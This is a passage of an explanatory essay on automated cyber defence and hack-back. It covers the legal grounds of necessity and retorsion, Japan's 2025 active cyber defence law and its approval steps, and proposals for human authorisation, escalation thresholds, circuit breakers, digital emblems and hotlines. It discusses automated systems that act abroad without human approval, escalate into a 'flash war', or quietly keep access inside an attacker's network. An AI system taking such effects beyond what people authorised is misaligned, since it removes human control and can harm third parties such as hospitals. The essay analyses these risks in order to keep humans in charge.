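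Two other legal grounds avoid the problem of attribution. One is the plea of necessity, which lets a state break an obligation if nothing else would protect one of its essential interests from grave and imminent peril. The state does not need to know who is behind the attack, so it might lawfully disable the hijacked hospital server in country B. But it may not seriously harm B's essential interests, and a working hospital is surely one of them. France holds that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case, which rules out a standing instruction to a machine.

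The other ground is retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts. For example, a state may block another country's traffic, slow its attacks or observe them through decoy machines. Most of these acts take place on the state's own network. Retorsion requires no attribution, notice or proportionality, and Stroppa considers it the only form of self-help that states can cautiously automate.

Stroppa also makes a riskier suggestion, that a system could automatically gain access to the attacker's network and leave that access unused until a person decides what to do. An opponent who discovered the intrusion could not know that further action required a person's approval.

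### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan has passed a law that permits hacking back but requires people to authorise it. Parliament adopted the law in May 2025, and operations began on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). When the police or the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, detect signs of a major attack, they may break into the servers involved and delete harmful programs. The Record reports that they may act before an attack takes place and that the military handles the most sophisticated cases.

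Most of the targets will probably be abroad. The government's overview, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), reports that 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic that Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. These addresses identify only the last machine the traffic came through, so the attackers themselves may have been elsewhere.

In Japan, several officials have a role between the detection of a cyberattack and a counterstrike. Under the act that amended the country's police law, the head of the national police designates officers with the necessary knowledge and skill to carry out counterstrikes. Under its guidelines, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the National Security Council is to discuss the policy for responding to an attack, typically a campaign of repeated attacks on a government body or an essential industry. Officers must also consult the foreign minister before acting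 on a computer abroad.

Security Affairs' *Japan passed a law allowing preemptive offensive cyber actions* reported that an independent committee must normally approve an operation in advance. If there is no time to ask, officers may act first and notify the committee afterwards. An attack that spreads in minutes leaves little time for approval, unlike a campaign that lasts weeks. If officers came to rely on the exception, the committee would mostly review operations too late to prevent them.

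Outsiders may never find out how often that happens. The Japanese blogger Jxck explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* (2026), a guide to the law, that the government will not make the operations public. The government's powers to collect and use communications data begin only on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officers will have to choose their targets without that data.

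The legality of the operations is also uncertain. Yamaguchi, a researcher at Japan's defence institute, concludes in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (2025) that some states could regard them as violations of sovereignty, but Japan might justify them as countermeasures or on grounds of necessity. Yamaguchi recommends preparing graduated responses to different kinds of attack, testing each measure beforehand so that its effects stay within the intended limits, and disclosing enough about an operation to defend it internationally.

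Critics in Japan see a greater danger. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) objects that an operation against a server abroad could count as a pre-emptive act of war. テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) reports that a senior government figure compared the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases, which comes close to confirming that fear.

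Politicians began calling for stronger measures when the system was less than a month old. Ziegler's *Japans Regierung kündigt harte Maßnahmen gegen Cyberangriffe an* (2026) reports that in late October, after a rise in attacks, the government announced it would disable the computers they came from. The opposition leader Yuichiro Tamaki suggested on 27 October that the system might already be obsolete, because attackers' AI operates without restrictions. 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026) reports that he called for a revised law. If the revision dropped the approvals to make responses faster, Japan's system would come much closer to what Snowden alleged about MonsterMind.

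### Keeping people in charge of effects abroad

Stroppa's analysis supports letting software act alone on a state's own network but requiring a person to authorise any effect abroad that could break the law. Csernatoni and Pawlak similarly want political approval and a documented risk assessment for high-risk uses. Approval is practical when the threat moves slowly. For example, in an operation announced in January 2024, the US government obtained a court's permission to remove malware from American home and office routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had hijacked.

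Other states would find it hard to check compliance, because the victim of a hack-back cannot tell from the code whether a person approved the attack. The state that acted could show its logs to a neutral examiner, but doing so would reveal its methods.

The main objection to a purely domestic defence is that it leaves the attacker's machines running. Zetter explains the case for retaliation, which is that attackers can keep altering their code to get past a filter, so a counterstrike may be more effective against future attacks. This objection is weak for traffic floods, at least, because Cloudflare's filters stop millions of them each quarter without interfering with the machines that send them.

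Yazdinejad and colleagues propose numerical limits for operators of essential infrastructure. Software would have to restrict its actions and refer the matter to a person if

t > T or c < τ_C or r > τ_R or x > τ_X,

where t is the time it has been acting, c its confidence, r the estimated risk and x the estimated effect on outsiders. The operator sets the four limits in advance. Third parties would audit protected logs and count how often the system asked for help needlessly or failed to ask when it should have. The weak point is x, because the software cannot observe a neighbour's network and may not know what depends on the connection it is about to cut. Rival states are also unlikely to open their logs to each other's auditors.

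Delays and circuit breakers are simpler. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and Scharre considers whether a similar mechanism could prevent a flash war. Suppose that in the earlier example A's system is allowed to strike back only three times an hour, while B's has no limit. The exchange ends after six replies, and the last does less than twice as much harm as the first attack. A single state can therefore break the loop without an agreement, while still blocking traffic on its own networks.

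Scharre objects that war has no referee who can stop both sides at once, so a state that pauses may fear that its opponent will take advantage of the pause. Others would also have to trust that the limit existed until an exercise or a real incident showed it working.

### Protected targets and digital emblems

In a 2018 *Nature* article, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, philosophers then at Oxford, called for red lines between legitimate and illegitimate targets. Csernatoni and Pawlak want hospitals, other essential civilian infrastructure and the systems that control nuclear weapons to be off limits. Violations would be easier to notice than a failure to get human approval, because a disabled hospital, for example, attracts attention, but investigators would still have to prove who was responsible.

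Taddeo and Floridi suggest that an international authority such as the UN Security Council should judge violations, but the Council's permanent members include several of the leading cyber powers and can veto its decisions. Csernatoni and Pawlak concede that international limits will work only if backed by credible deterrence, and that Europe lacks the capabilities to provide it.

Automatic systems also have to recognise protected targets, but they cannot tell from an internet address that a server belongs to a hospital. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a digital emblem for this purpose in 2022. Like the red cross on a hospital roof, it would mark a machine or its data as protected, and a program could check for it in a fraction of a second before acting.

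Critics worry that the emblem would guide criminals to poorly defended targets, or that attackers would display it falsely. A cryptographic signature can prevent simple forgery, but it proves only who issued the emblem, not who controls the machine. In the five-step example, the attackers in C would be working from a server with a genuine emblem. A's system should then block the server's traffic on A's own network and take no action against the server itself. Nobody outside A could verify that A's software looked for the emblem. The red cross also has legal force mainly in armed conflict, and most cyber operations happen in peacetime.

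### Hotlines and shared tests

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct telephone line for cyber incidents and to exchange messages through the centres they already used to reduce nuclear risks. The United Nations opened a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents in 2024. Each side can easily check compliance because it knows whether the other answered.

The objection is that officials would be too slow. Even if they reached each other within five minutes, the flash war would already be 30 replies long. Yazdinejad and colleagues therefore want operators to agree in advance on channels and common terms for telling neighbours when an automatic action affects them, and to measure how long each notice takes. In the five-step example, a message naming the server and the reason for disabling it could reach B before anyone there found the intrusion. B would still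 have to decide whether to believe the message, since a real attacker could send the same one.

Governments can also discuss beforehand which acts they would consider hostile. A joint working group of Chinese and European experts on international law in cyberspace produced GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024).

Taddeo and Floridi also propose that allies test their automatic defences against each other before using them. NATO's cyber centre runs Locked Shields, in which teams of people defend networks against live attacks. A similar exercise between machines could expose a loop that neither country would find by testing its system alone, and the participants could verify the results together.

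But allies are the least likely to fight a flash war, and rivals have good reasons to hide how their systems behave. A state could test its system against a simulated rival instead, but a good result would be weak evidence of how the system would perform against a real one. Outside its simulator, the Vejde agent that had trained without false alarms did worse than a defender that did nothing.
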